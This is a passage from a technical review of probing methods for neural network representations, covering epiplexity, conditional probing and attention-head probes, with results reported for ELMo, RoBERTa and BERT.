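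$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P}\left\{|P|+\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac1{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

The total has two parts:

$$S_T(X)=|P^\star|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac1{P^\star(X)}\right].$$

Epiplexity is the length of the program in bits and represents the structure an observer can learn. Time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that observer. Random bits have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. The same is true of a secure pseudorandom generator's output when the observer is limited to polynomial time.

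Simple rules can produce either kind of information. In one experiment, language models predicted the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton, a rule that updates each cell from its own state and its two neighbours'. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the models learned quickly, so both measures were low. Rule 30's output looked almost entirely random to them. Rule 54 produces complex but partly predictable patterns, and its epiplexity was high.

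More computation doesn't always reveal more structure. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity first rose with the available computation, as models learned more about the patterns, then dropped sharply once a model had enough computation to simulate the rule step by step, which requires a much shorter program.

Unlike V-information, this approach counts the bits needed to build knowledge into a program. A program that decrypts messages may contain the private key, but the key makes the program longer and is worth including only if it saves more bits than it adds. The practical estimates also count the computation used in training. But they are slow to compute, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that they don't naturally provide an easily computed signal that could guide the training of a representation.

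Both measures have conditional versions, $S_T(Y\mid R)$ and $H_T(Y\mid R)$, in which the program predicts a property from a representation. Suppose one representation stores a balanced yes-or-no label in a single coordinate, and another is independent of the label. The best program is very short in both cases. For the first representation it reads the coordinate, and for the second it always gives a probability of one half. Conditional epiplexity is therefore low for both, although only the first contains information about the label. Epiplexity measures how much an observer has to learn to make the best predictions its limited computation allows, much like the number of bits used to describe the probe in Voita and Titov's codes. The conditional time-bounded entropy distinguishes the two representations, since it is close to zero for the first and 1 bit per label for the second.

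## Conditional probing: what a layer adds to a baseline

V-information covers everything an observer can extract about a property, including what was already easy to extract from the network's input. To find out what a layer adds, researchers usually also probe a baseline, such as word vectors that ignore context, and subtract its result from the layer's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Conditional probing* that this can be badly misleading. Suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Such cases are fairly rare, so a probe on this layer does worse than a probe on the word vectors, and the subtraction suggests that the layer adds nothing, even though it contains exactly the information the word vectors lack.

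### Two probes that share a baseline

Their solution, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes. If $B$ is the baseline vector and $R$ the representation, one probe receives the two joined together, $[B;R]$, and the other receives $[B;\mathbf 0]$, with zeros in place of the representation. Any other constant would do, and so would a probe trained on $B$ alone. When the score is the log loss, the difference between the two losses estimates the conditional V-information:

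$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R)=I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B).$$

Hewitt and colleagues call the older method baselined probing. It estimates a different quantity:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)-I_{\mathcal V}(B\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R).$$

For example, take a text with only three words. "Music" is always a noun and "hear" is always a verb, and each makes up three eighths of the text. The remaining quarter is "love", which is a noun half the time. The baseline identifies the word. The representation is a single number: $+1$ when "love" is a noun, $-1$ when it is a verb, and 0 for the other two words. The best linear readouts approach these losses, in bits:

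| Input to the probe | "Music" and "hear" | "Love" | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Representation | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Baselined probing gives $0.25-0.75=-0.5$ bits. Conditional probing gives $0.25-0=0.25$ bits, which is all the uncertainty that the baseline left.

The gap between the two measures has a meaning of its own. Subtracting the second formula from the first leaves

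$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R)=I_{\mathcal V}(B\to Y\mid R),$$

which is what the baseline would add to the representation, here 0.75 bits. With mutual information, this gap is zero whenever the representation determines the baseline, so Pimentel and colleagues could write their gain either as a difference or as a conditional information. For a restricted observer the two come apart, because a vector can determine the word without a linear readout being able to recover it.

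A layer can give a positive result even if it adds no new information in Shannon's sense. In the puzzle of the two signs, let the baseline be the two coordinates and the representation be their product. The product adds no mutual information, since the coordinates determine it, but it adds 1 bit of conditional V-information for linear readouts. A positive result can therefore reflect context that the layer has brought in, a more convenient form of the baseline's own information, or both.

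### Ignoring one input out of several

Xu and colleagues' definition uses an empty input to represent not knowing the representation. With several inputs, the definition would need separate conditions for every subset the observer might not know, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Hewitt and colleagues replaced the empty input with a constant and restated optional ignorance to require that, for any function in the class and any fixed values of the unknown inputs, the class also contains a function that ignores those inputs and makes the same predictions as the original function does at the fixed values.

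Linear readouts meet this condition too, so their conditional V-information is never negative. Hewitt and colleagues give MLPs whose first layer is frozen at random weights as an example of a class that fails the condition. The frozen layer mixes the inputs, so the observer can't ignore one and keep the other.

### ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and Liang had left open whether ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second or only makes the word easier to recognize. The experiments test this directly by using layer 0's word vectors as the baseline.

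Hewitt and colleagues probed for five properties: parts of speech in a coarse set of 17 tags and in a finer English set, dependency labels, named entities, and whether a sentence expresses positive or negative sentiment. Every probe was a linear readout. For sentiment, the probe used the average of the sentence's word vectors. The results for ELMo, in bits, were:

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
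|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse parts of speech, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the lead came from easier access to the word, and this explains about half of it.

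In the sentiment row, the conditional figure for layer 1 is lower than the baselined one. This is impossible for the true values, because the difference between them is itself a V-information and cannot be negative. The estimates must therefore be off by about 0.01 bits, at least for sentiment. That is as large as the remaining difference between the layers for fine parts of speech and for named entities.

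RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its word vectors, gives a clearer picture. For coarse parts of speech, a probe on layer 0 left 0.336 bits of uncertainty. Subtracting the other losses from this figure gives the last two columns:

| Layer | Loss, layer alone | Loss, with layer 0 added | Baselined | Conditional |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.227 |
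| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.228 |
| 11 | 0.154 | 0.111 | 0.182 | 0.225 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.220 |

Measured by subtraction, the information falls by a fifth between layers 4 and 12, but measured conditionally it falls by only about 3%. The upper layers mostly lose information that the word vectors already provided, while the information that depends on context stays accessible almost to the end. The effect is weaker for dependency labels, where the baselined figure falls by 0.119 bits between layers 4 and 12 and the conditional figure by 0.089 bits. For named entities and sentiment, the baseline makes little difference to the trend.

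### The observer class as a hypothesis

All of these figures are for linear readouts, and another observer class could give different ones. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which class is correct. They treat the class as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, which the researcher should choose for reasons outside the theory. Using linear readouts, for instance, means proposing that a weighted sum of coordinates gives the part of speech. In 2019, Hewitt and Christopher Manning had proposed something more specific, that syntax trees appear as squared distances between word vectors after a linear transformation. Others then suggested hyperbolic space, or a kernel modelled on attention.

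On this view, a small class of functions is attractive because finding a property with it supports a stronger claim. Ivanova and colleagues argue that simpler functions make for more interesting findings, since a highly nonlinear network need not arrange a property so simply. They also think the right probe depends on the research goal. Hewitt and colleagues place V-information under only one of Ivanova and colleagues' goals, discovering emergent structure. Ivanova and colleagues list usability by downstream units as a separate goal, which calls for a decoder that imitates those units.

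Lee and Kondor take almost the opposite approach. They deliberately leave the property unspecified and ask what conditions any probe family should satisfy. The two approaches differ on hypotheses such as "one particular coordinate encodes this property". This is a legitimate hypothesis about a given network, and the class of readouts that use only that coordinate expresses it. But that class is not stable under changes of coordinates, so Lee and Kondor would exclude it. Which approach is right depends on whether the claim is about this network's neurons or about information that any equivalent network would share.

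### Does a network know what it makes easier to predict?

Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, goes further and argues that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". The essay imagines boxes that take in hard logic puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. One box prints a string made up of two nonsense words, one standing for "true" and the other for "false", though nobody has said which is which. A scientist who works out the code can read off the solution, so Hewitt considers the box to know it. Another box prints a unique serial number for every puzzle. The serial number determines the puzzle and hence the answer, so both boxes' outputs have the same mutual information with the solution. But the serial number doesn't make the answer any easier to find, so this box knows nothing about solutions.

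A network may make a property easy to predict and never use it. Hewitt accepts this objection but considers it beside the point for networks that other systems are built on. People fine-tune these networks or reuse their middle layers, and may never look at the original predictions, so it matters what they could extract. This is a good reason to measure extractability, but a weaker reason to call it knowledge, and Hewitt concedes that one could equally say a book knows things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte, 2026) distinguishes representations as information, as usable and as used. Hewitt's criterion shows only that a representation is usable.

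An untrained network can also meet the criterion. One like Hewitt and Liang's can make parts of speech easier to predict than they are from the word alone, so by Hewitt's definition it would know something about grammar. Conditional probing partly fixes this, because the researcher can choose any baseline, including the output of an untrained copy of the network.

Another worry is that a network would seem to gain usable information whenever researchers invented a better decoder. Hewitt prefers to answer that the better decoder was always possible, so each successful probe gives only a lower bound on the usable information in the network.

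### Floors, ceilings and headroom

How large a conditional gain looks depends on how much the baseline leaves to explain. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tried to predict when two language models had made a mistake. In one task the models had to supply the catalogue identifier of a hacking technique or software weakness, and an error meant inventing an identifier that does not exist. The other task was multiple choice. The baseline combined the prompt, the response, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. The scores are AUROCs, so the gains are not V-information, but the comparison has the same form. The last column divides the gain by the distance between the baseline and a perfect score of 1:

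| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |

On identifiers, the hidden states add a little, but subtraction would give them a negative value. The gains differ by a factor of 37, but the shares of the remaining distance are much closer. Llama's large gain on multiple choice came partly from a weak baseline, which included only the text of the chosen option. When the baseline also included Llama's full response, the gain fell to 0.0387, or 17% of the remaining distance.

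A perfect score may be out of reach even for someone who has the whole input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore pairs the baseline with an upper limit. The floor, $\rho_O^2$, is the highest $R^2$ that any predictor can achieve from a chosen set of simple inputs $O$. The ceiling, $\rho_I^2$, is the highest that any predictor can achieve from the full input $I$, and the difference between them is the headroom. If $\rho_{O,R}^2$ is the score of a probe that receives both the simple inputs and the representation, the share of headroom it recovers is

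$$U=\frac{\rho_{O,R}^2-\rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}.$$

The numerator is conditional probing with $O$ as the baseline, measured in $R^2$.

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a transformer needs each study's sampling variance, which it receives, and the amount by which the true effects differ between studies, which it must infer from the reported results. The probe's target was the log of the studies' total precision, and the floor came from the sampling variances alone. When Garg moved to data in which sampling noise dominated, the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The conditional gain also fell, from 0.58 to 0.31, but the share stayed at 0.95, so the smaller gain did not mean that the representation had become much worse.

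That share is probably too high. Garg used linear decoders throughout this comparison, and they gave an estimate of 0.63 for the original ceiling, whereas the exact value was 0.82. The best probes on the representation alone recovered 78% of the gap between the exact floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. The share depends on the decoder, but either way the representation did not degrade and the data became less informative.

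Headroom can disappear because the target stops depending on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor, or because the input stops revealing that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. Here the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09 while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so most of the loss came from the input revealing less about the hidden quantity.

The data processing inequality guarantees that no representation can exceed the true ceiling, but it fails for V-information, which measures only what a restricted observer can extract. A linear readout can easily extract more from a layer than from the raw input, so a ceiling estimated with linear readouts is not a real limit.

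Garg also computed floors for well-known probes of language models, mostly with the ceiling set to 1. For the Othello network, the floor came from a record of which player placed each disc, ignoring any later flips. This floor was 80% accuracy on whether a square was black, white or empty, while a linear probe on the network reached 74%. Adding the network's representation to a linear probe on the placement record lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. When discs were labelled "mine" or "yours" instead, adding the representation raised accuracy by 18 points, so for these labels the activations give a linear probe information that the placement record doesn't.

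Other probes do less well against a baseline. Researchers had used probes to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier that counted words and character sequences in the conversations reached 92–98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so, as Garg notes, the result does not establish whether the model represents its user.

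## Matching the probe to a component of the network

A baseline makes a probe's result easier to interpret, but the researcher still has to choose the observer class. Ivanova and colleagues suggested using a decoder that imitates the later parts of a network to find out what information those parts could use. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) made this a general rule in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. To measure how much information a component could extract from the representations it receives, they use a probe with the same architecture as the component. The observer class $\mathcal V$ is then the set of functions the component could compute across all settings of its weights, and the V-information for that class is the amount the component could extract.

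### How the principle relates to the older rules

Alain and Bengio's choice of linear probes is a special case of matching the probe to a component of the network. A probe with the same form as the network's last step, but with any weights and as many outputs as the property needs, is a linear readout. At an earlier layer, the matching probe would have the form of an attention head or an MLP.

The principle can also agree with the rule of using the strongest probe. If a component is flexible enough to compute the true probabilities $p(y\mid r)$, its V-information equals the mutual information, which was the target in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. For less flexible components, Pimentel and colleagues measure the difference with the V-coefficient, the share of the mutual information that the class can extract:

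$$C_{\mathcal V}=\frac{I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)}{I(Y;R)}.$$

They add that the principle implicitly controls for ease of extraction, because the component's form limits the probe's capacity. This is only loosely true, since the principle doesn't favor simpler probes or account for how many labels it takes to train the probe well. Their own probe has two 64-by-768 matrices, or 98,304 weights, nearly three times as many as a linear probe that predicts 45 parts of speech from the same vectors.

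### An attention head as a probe

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads that work in parallel. Pimentel and colleagues chose to imitate a single head because attention heads are the only components that take in vectors from more than one position. Many researchers had also claimed that transformers use syntax when they compute attention.

A head has a query matrix $Q$ and a key matrix $K$. It scores each pair of words and turns the scores into attention weights:

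$$\alpha_{ij}=(Qr_i)\cdot(Kr_j),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'}e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the vector of word $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of word $i$'s attention that goes to word $j$. Real heads also divide the scores by a constant, which the matrices can absorb.

The score equals $r_i^\top B\,r_j$ with $B=Q^\top K$. As *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) points out, the rank of $B$ cannot exceed the head's dimension, which is 64 here. The probe is therefore a low-rank version of the bilinear probe that Hewitt and Liang used for dependency edges. It is also a sum of 64 products of linear scores, much like the low-rank probes that Lee and Kondor favour for reasons of symmetry. The researcher chooses the rank of their probes, whereas the network's architecture fixes it here.

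The property is the sentence's whole dependency tree. Every word in the tree attaches to one parent, which is another word or, for exactly one word, an artificial root. The probe multiplies the attention weights along a tree's edges and divides by the total for all possible trees:

$$q(y\mid r)=\frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in y}w_{ij}}{\sum_{y'}\prod_{(i,j)\in y'}w_{ij}}.$$

For example, suppose a head gives these weights for "they love music", with no attention from a word to itself:

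| Word | Weight on "they" | Weight on "love" | Weight on "music" | Weight on root |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| they | – | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| love | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| music | 0.1 | 0.8 | – | 0.1 |

In the correct tree, "love" attaches to the root and the other two words attach to "love", so the product is $0.8\times0.6\times0.8=0.384$. The products of all nine possible trees add up to 0.52, so the correct tree has a probability of 0.74 and the log loss is 0.44 bits. A 15-word sentence has $15^{14}$ possible trees, about 29 quadrillion, but the matrix–tree theorem gives the sum of their products as a determinant, which a computer can calculate quickly.

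The observer class contains the function $q$ for every possible pair of matrices:

$$\mathcal V=\{q_{Q,K}: Q,K\in\mathbb R^{64\times768}\}.$$

Pimentel and colleagues froze the network, started $Q$ and $K$ at random values, and trained them to minimize the log loss on annotated sentences. The probe computes attention weights as a real head does, but then normalizes over trees, whereas a real head uses the weights to average further vectors computed from the words and passes the result on. The probe therefore measures how much syntax could shape a head's attention, which was their question, but not everything the head could send to later layers.

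The V-entropy without an input is also complicated here, because the probe still needs the sentence's length to produce a tree with the right number of words. Pimentel and colleagues therefore replaced the network's vectors with trained vectors for word positions, and V-information here measures the improvement over this position-only probe. But a probe that receives BERT's vectors may be unable to ignore everything in them except position, so optional ignorance can fail and the V-information could in principle be negative. The position-only probe may also be unable to match the true frequencies of the trees. In that case the V-information could in principle exceed the mutual information, although Pimentel and colleagues describe mutual information as an upper bound.

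### How much syntax a head could extract

They applied the probe to multilingual BERT in Basque, English, Tamil and Turkish, and to two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, in English. To estimate the mutual information, they used a larger parser that could pass each word's vector through an MLP before scoring the pairs. They trained 50 versions of it and used the best estimate for each language. The English results, at the layer where each model did best, were:

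| Model | Layer | V-information (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | V-coefficient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 31.2 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 89% |

A single attention head could thus extract most of the syntax that a much more flexible parser found. The percentages are uncertain because both numbers come from trained probes. The true V-coefficients are lower if the larger parser missed some information, and higher if training failed to find the best attention head.

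The mutual information is the same for all three models because Pimentel and colleagues assume that the vectors preserve the whole sentence. Under this assumption, the vectors of an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture also contain 31.2 bits about the tree, but the attentional probe could not extract most of the syntax from them. Training must have put the information into a form that an attention head can use.

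A "structural" probe, inspired by Hewitt and Manning's probe for syntax trees, used the same matrix for queries and keys as a comparison. Its scores are symmetric, so "they" scores the same with "love" as "love" does with "they". The edges still have a direction, because once a word is attached to the root, every other edge must point away from the root. This probe extracted at most about 23 bits in English, five fewer than the attentional probe. A real head can use different matrices for queries and keys, so the structural probe underestimated what a head could extract. A probe meant to measure this should therefore not be simpler than the component.

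The pattern held in all four languages. The sentences contained about 31 bits of syntax in English, Basque and Tamil but only about 15 in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower Turkish figure to shorter sentences, which averaged 10 words, against 13 in Basque, 15 in English and 17 in Tamil. That is roughly 1.5 bits per word in Turkish and between 1.8 and 2.4 in the others, so length probably explains much of the difference but not all. All the trees follow Universal Dependencies conventions, and a different theory of grammar could give different figures.

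### BERT's own attention heads

These results are for heads with newly trained weights. In a final experiment, Pimentel and colleagues put the attention weights from BERT's own heads into the formula for tree probabilities, without training anything, and measured how many words received the correct parent. None came close to reproducing the syntax trees, and all did far worse than the attentional probe.

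Earlier studies of individual heads found much the same. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) found heads in BERT and RoBERTa that specialized in particular relations, but none that recovered whole trees much better than a trivial baseline. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), the best single head found the correct parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. But one head matched direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and another matched determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3%. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) reviews reports of heads for many other relations, including subjects and adjectives.

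BERT may therefore divide syntax among its heads, as Pimentel and colleagues suggest. *What Does BERT Look At?* tested this by combining the attention weights of all the heads. A fixed weighted sum found 61% of the parents, and a sum whose weights depended on the two words found 77%. A small network that received only word vectors and the distance between the words reached 58%. Together the heads clearly contain syntactic information, but the researchers had to use annotated sentences to learn how to combine them, so the 77% is another measure of what someone could extract.

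The test with BERT's own weights could also miss syntax that a single head tracks. It assumes that a head marks a word's parent by attending to that parent. A head that always attended to the word just after the parent would do badly on the test, even though anyone who knew the pattern could recover the tree from the head's weights.

In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied how training on syntax changes BERT's attention heads. They attached a parser to multilingual BERT and fine-tuned chosen parts of the model on dependency trees in 18 languages. In English, trees decoded from the best head before fine-tuning had 47% of the correct edges, ignoring direction, compared with 36% for a baseline that linked neighbouring words. Fine-tuning only the query and key matrices, along with the parser, raised the 47% to 65%.

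That is some evidence that BERT's heads can learn to follow syntax, but the scores come from the same sentences used for fine-tuning. The improvement also varied greatly by language. The French score rose from 41% to 43%, while the Japanese score fell from 45% to 44%. Fine-tuning changed the heads in every layer, which also changed the representations that later heads received. When Ravishankar and colleagues updated only the value matrices, which determine what information a head passes on, the English score reached 64% even though every head kept its old query and key matrices. The attentional probe keeps the representations fixed, so changes in them can't explain its score.

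### What "could extract" means

If $\theta_0$ stands for the trained weights of one of BERT's heads, then $q_{\theta_0}$ is one of the functions in $\mathcal V$, and so

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)\le \mathbb E\left[-\log_2 q_{\theta_0}(Y\mid R)\right].$$

The best head in the class predicts the tree at least as well as BERT's trained head, so Pimentel and colleagues call the V-information an upper bound on what the component extracts. They describe the bound as strictly larger, but it would equal the amount extracted if BERT's head had the best possible weights for syntax. They don't say how large the gap usually is. The bound also covers only one head. A layer of multilingual BERT has twelve (their paper gives eight), which together might extract more than the best single head.

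So "could" refers to what the head's architecture and the representations it receives make possible. A head of this shape would recover most of the tree if it had suitable weights, but BERT may not have learned them. Pimentel and colleagues compare their method to an ablation study in reverse. In an ablation study, researchers remove a component and see how the network's performance changes. Here, they keep everything before the component and ask how well the component could do a chosen task.

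Arguments for small probes often rely on the same sense of "could". *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares probing to a scavenger hunt: if someone else can follow the clues, it does not mean that I can, but if a child can follow them, surely I can too. By analogy, the much larger network could learn whatever a small linear probe can learn from a representation. This is reasonable for a network that can still learn, but a trained network has fixed weights and may never have learned to use that information. Barez and colleagues note that some decodable information may be left over from earlier processing. A matched probe would count that information too.

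Evidence on whether networks use the information that probes find is mixed. For instance, Timkey and Linzen (2026) found in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* that redirecting four GPT-2 heads that track a verb's subject shifted the model's predictions only partly.

### Later probes and larger components

Later probes have borrowed parts of network architectures for other purposes. The detectors that Kramár and colleagues describe include "attention probes", which combine the vectors of a whole text into one score. The weight on each token depends on its activations, as in a transformer's attention head. But each head of the probe has a single learned query vector, whereas a transformer's head computes a new query at every position. The probe also passes the activations through its own MLP first. Its accuracy therefore doesn't measure what any component of the model could extract.

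Using a network's own parts does not guarantee a more informative result either. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (2026) studied a confidence measure for predictive coding networks, which settle on an answer by repeated inference. The measure depends on all of the network's layers, yet it reduced to the confidence already given by the softmax output. The paper recommends checking in advance whether a new probe's score merely rises and falls with a simpler one.

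Spiridonov and colleagues' 2026 work on reconstructing image patches comes closer to the principle in one respect, because each patch is exactly the part of the input that a convolutional layer's filters process at one time. But the decoder works in the opposite direction from the network, and no later layer has to reconstruct an earlier layer's input. The decoder would need the same form as the next layer to measure what that layer could extract about a property.

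Training made syntax easier for an attention head to extract, but it usually made image patches slightly harder to reconstruct. In 10 of their 13 networks, a linear decoder recovered a smaller share of a patch's variance, averaged over layers, with trained weights than with random ones. The difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on small images. The results for syntax and images are compatible because the reconstruction score depends on every detail of a patch, including details the network doesn't need.

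Applying the principle to larger components is harder because the probe becomes harder to train. Pimentel and colleagues split a probe's measured loss into four parts:

$$L_{\text{test}}=H(Y\mid R)+\varepsilon_{\text{class}}+\varepsilon_{\text{training}}+\varepsilon_{\text{sampling}}.$$

The first error is the information that even the best function in the class cannot extract, which is the restriction the researcher wants to impose. The second comes from failing to find that function, and the third from testing on a finite sample. For one attention head, they expect the second error to be fairly small. If the class were as large as the whole of BERT, its best function could extract almost all the information, so most of the error would come from training. Differences between two layers might then reflect only which probe was easier to train. For such cases they suggest a measure that takes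 the amount of training data into account, such as Bayesian mutual information.

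## Defining the observer by what later layers compute

A representation usually reaches more than one attention head, so measuring what the rest of the network could extract from it requires an observer class that covers all the later layers together. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) called information usable if later layers could easily extract it to solve the task, but they measured it with a small separate network rather than with the later layers.

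Defining the observer by the later layers gives two observer classes. In the architecture class, the later layers' weights can vary, and in the frozen class, they are fixed at their trained values. The derivations below start from Xu and colleagues' definitions but are original to this section.

### The two classes

Let $F_{\ell\to m}$ be the function that the trained network computes from layer $\ell$ to layer $m$, so that $R_m=F_{\ell\to m}(R_\ell)$. When $m=\ell$, this function changes nothing. Let $\mathcal A$ be the class of linear readouts and $L$ the last hidden layer. The frozen class is

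$$\mathcal F_\ell=\{\,g\circ F_{\ell\to m}:\ \ell\le m\le L,\ g\in\mathcal A\,\}.$$

Each function in it runs the trained network up to some layer $m$ and applies a linear readout there. The architecture class also lets the weights $w$ of the intervening layers take any values:

$$\mathcal W_\ell=\{\,g\circ F^{\,w}_{\ell\to m}:\ \ell\le m\le L,\ g\in\mathcal A,\ w\text{ any weights}\,\}.$$

An experiment by Kleinman and colleagues shows why the readout should be allowed at any later layer. They trained a network to report the direction, left or right, of the target whose colour matched the dominant colour of a red and green checkerboard. Its inputs were the proportions of red and green squares and the colours of the two targets. Computing the direction requires the dominant colour, but the targets' colours are random, so the direction alone gives no information about the dominant colour.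 After training, the last hidden layer of a small network had 1 bit of usable information about the direction and almost none about the dominant colour. A frozen observer with a readout only at that layer would miss the dominant colour, but a readout at an earlier layer can recover it before the network discards it.

Both classes satisfy optional ignorance. If a function in either class can output a distribution $P$, then setting the readout's weights to zero and its constants to $\log P$ gives a function that outputs $P$ for every representation, and the observer can use the same $P$ without an input. V-information is therefore never negative, and the entropy without an input is $H(Y)$, as with linear readouts alone. Freezing a network's parameters can break the condition, but not here, because the readout comes after the frozen layers and its weights remain free.

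Conditional probing needs more care. If a baseline passes through the frozen layers together with the representation, the observer may be unable to ignore one and keep the other, as in Hewitt and colleagues' example of an MLP with a frozen random first layer. Sending the baseline vector $v$ straight to the readout avoids the problem:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W F_{\ell\to m}(r)+Uv+b\bigr).$$

The observer can ignore the representation by setting $W$ to zero, or the baseline by setting $U$ to zero. The constant $b$ can absorb any fixed contribution from the ignored input.

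### Three consequences

Finding the best function in the frozen class means choosing a layer and then the best linear readout at that layer:

$$\begin{aligned}
H_{\mathcal F_\ell}(Y\mid R_\ell)
&=\min_{m\ge\ell}\ \inf_{g\in\mathcal A}\ \mathbb E\bigl[-\log_2 g[F_{\ell\to m}(R_\ell)](Y)\bigr]\\
&=\min_{m\ge\ell}\ H_{\mathcal A}(Y\mid R_m).
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting both sides from $H(Y)$ gives

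$$I_{\mathcal F_\ell}(R_\ell\to Y)=\max_{m\ge\ell}\ I_{\mathcal A}(R_m\to Y).$$

So the frozen-class information at a layer equals the best linear-readout information at that layer or any later one. A researcher who has trained a linear probe at every layer can calculate it without training anything else. For example, these are Hewitt and colleagues' losses for coarse parts of speech at six of RoBERTa's layers, with the lowest loss from each layer onwards:

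| Layer | Loss of the linear readout (bits) | Lowest loss at this or a later listed layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.336 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| 11 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.161 |

The linear readout improves up to layer 4 and then gets worse. The frozen-class loss stays the same up to layer 4, because an observer who can run the layers leading to layer 4 can already use anything that layer makes linear. With real data, the researcher should choose the best layer on one set of examples and measure its loss on another, since the lowest of several noisy losses tends to be too low.

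Secondly, neither measure can increase with depth:

$$I_{\mathcal F_{\ell+1}}(R_{\ell+1}\to Y)\le I_{\mathcal F_\ell}(R_\ell\to Y),\qquad
I_{\mathcal W_{\ell+1}}(R_{\ell+1}\to Y)\le I_{\mathcal W_\ell}(R_\ell\to Y).$$

For the frozen class, moving one layer deeper removes a layer from the maximum. For the architecture class, take any function of $R_{\ell+1}$ that the deeper observer can use. The shallower observer can apply the trained layer $\ell+1$ to $R_\ell$ and then use the same function, because the trained weights are among the possible weights. This argument requires each layer's weights to vary separately. ALBERT uses the same weights in all its layers, so the result holds for it only if its architecture class allows the weights to differ between layers.

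Both new measures therefore obey a data processing rule along the network, though not for arbitrary functions of a representation. V-information can still increase with depth for a fixed observer class, but here the observer loses a layer at each step. Kleinman and colleagues measured every layer with a separate decoder, and in their larger networks the usable information about direction increased with depth. Neither new measure could show such an increase. They can show where a property stops being available, but finding the layer that made it easier to read still requires comparing layers using the same readout.

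The third consequence is an ordering:

$$I_{\mathcal A}(R_\ell\to Y)\le I_{\mathcal F_\ell}(R_\ell\to Y)\le I_{\mathcal W_\ell}(R_\ell\to Y)\le I(Y;R_\ell).$$

The frozen class contains every linear readout of $R_\ell$, the architecture class contains the frozen class, and mutual information corresponds to the class of all functions. Enlarging the class cannot raise the conditional entropy, and the entropy without an input is $H(Y)$ in all four cases.

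### An example with one number

Suppose the representation is a single number $h$, which is $-1$, 0 or 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The property is its absolute value, $Y=|h|$, so $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and has an entropy of 1 bit. Since $h$ determines $Y$, their mutual information is also 1 bit.

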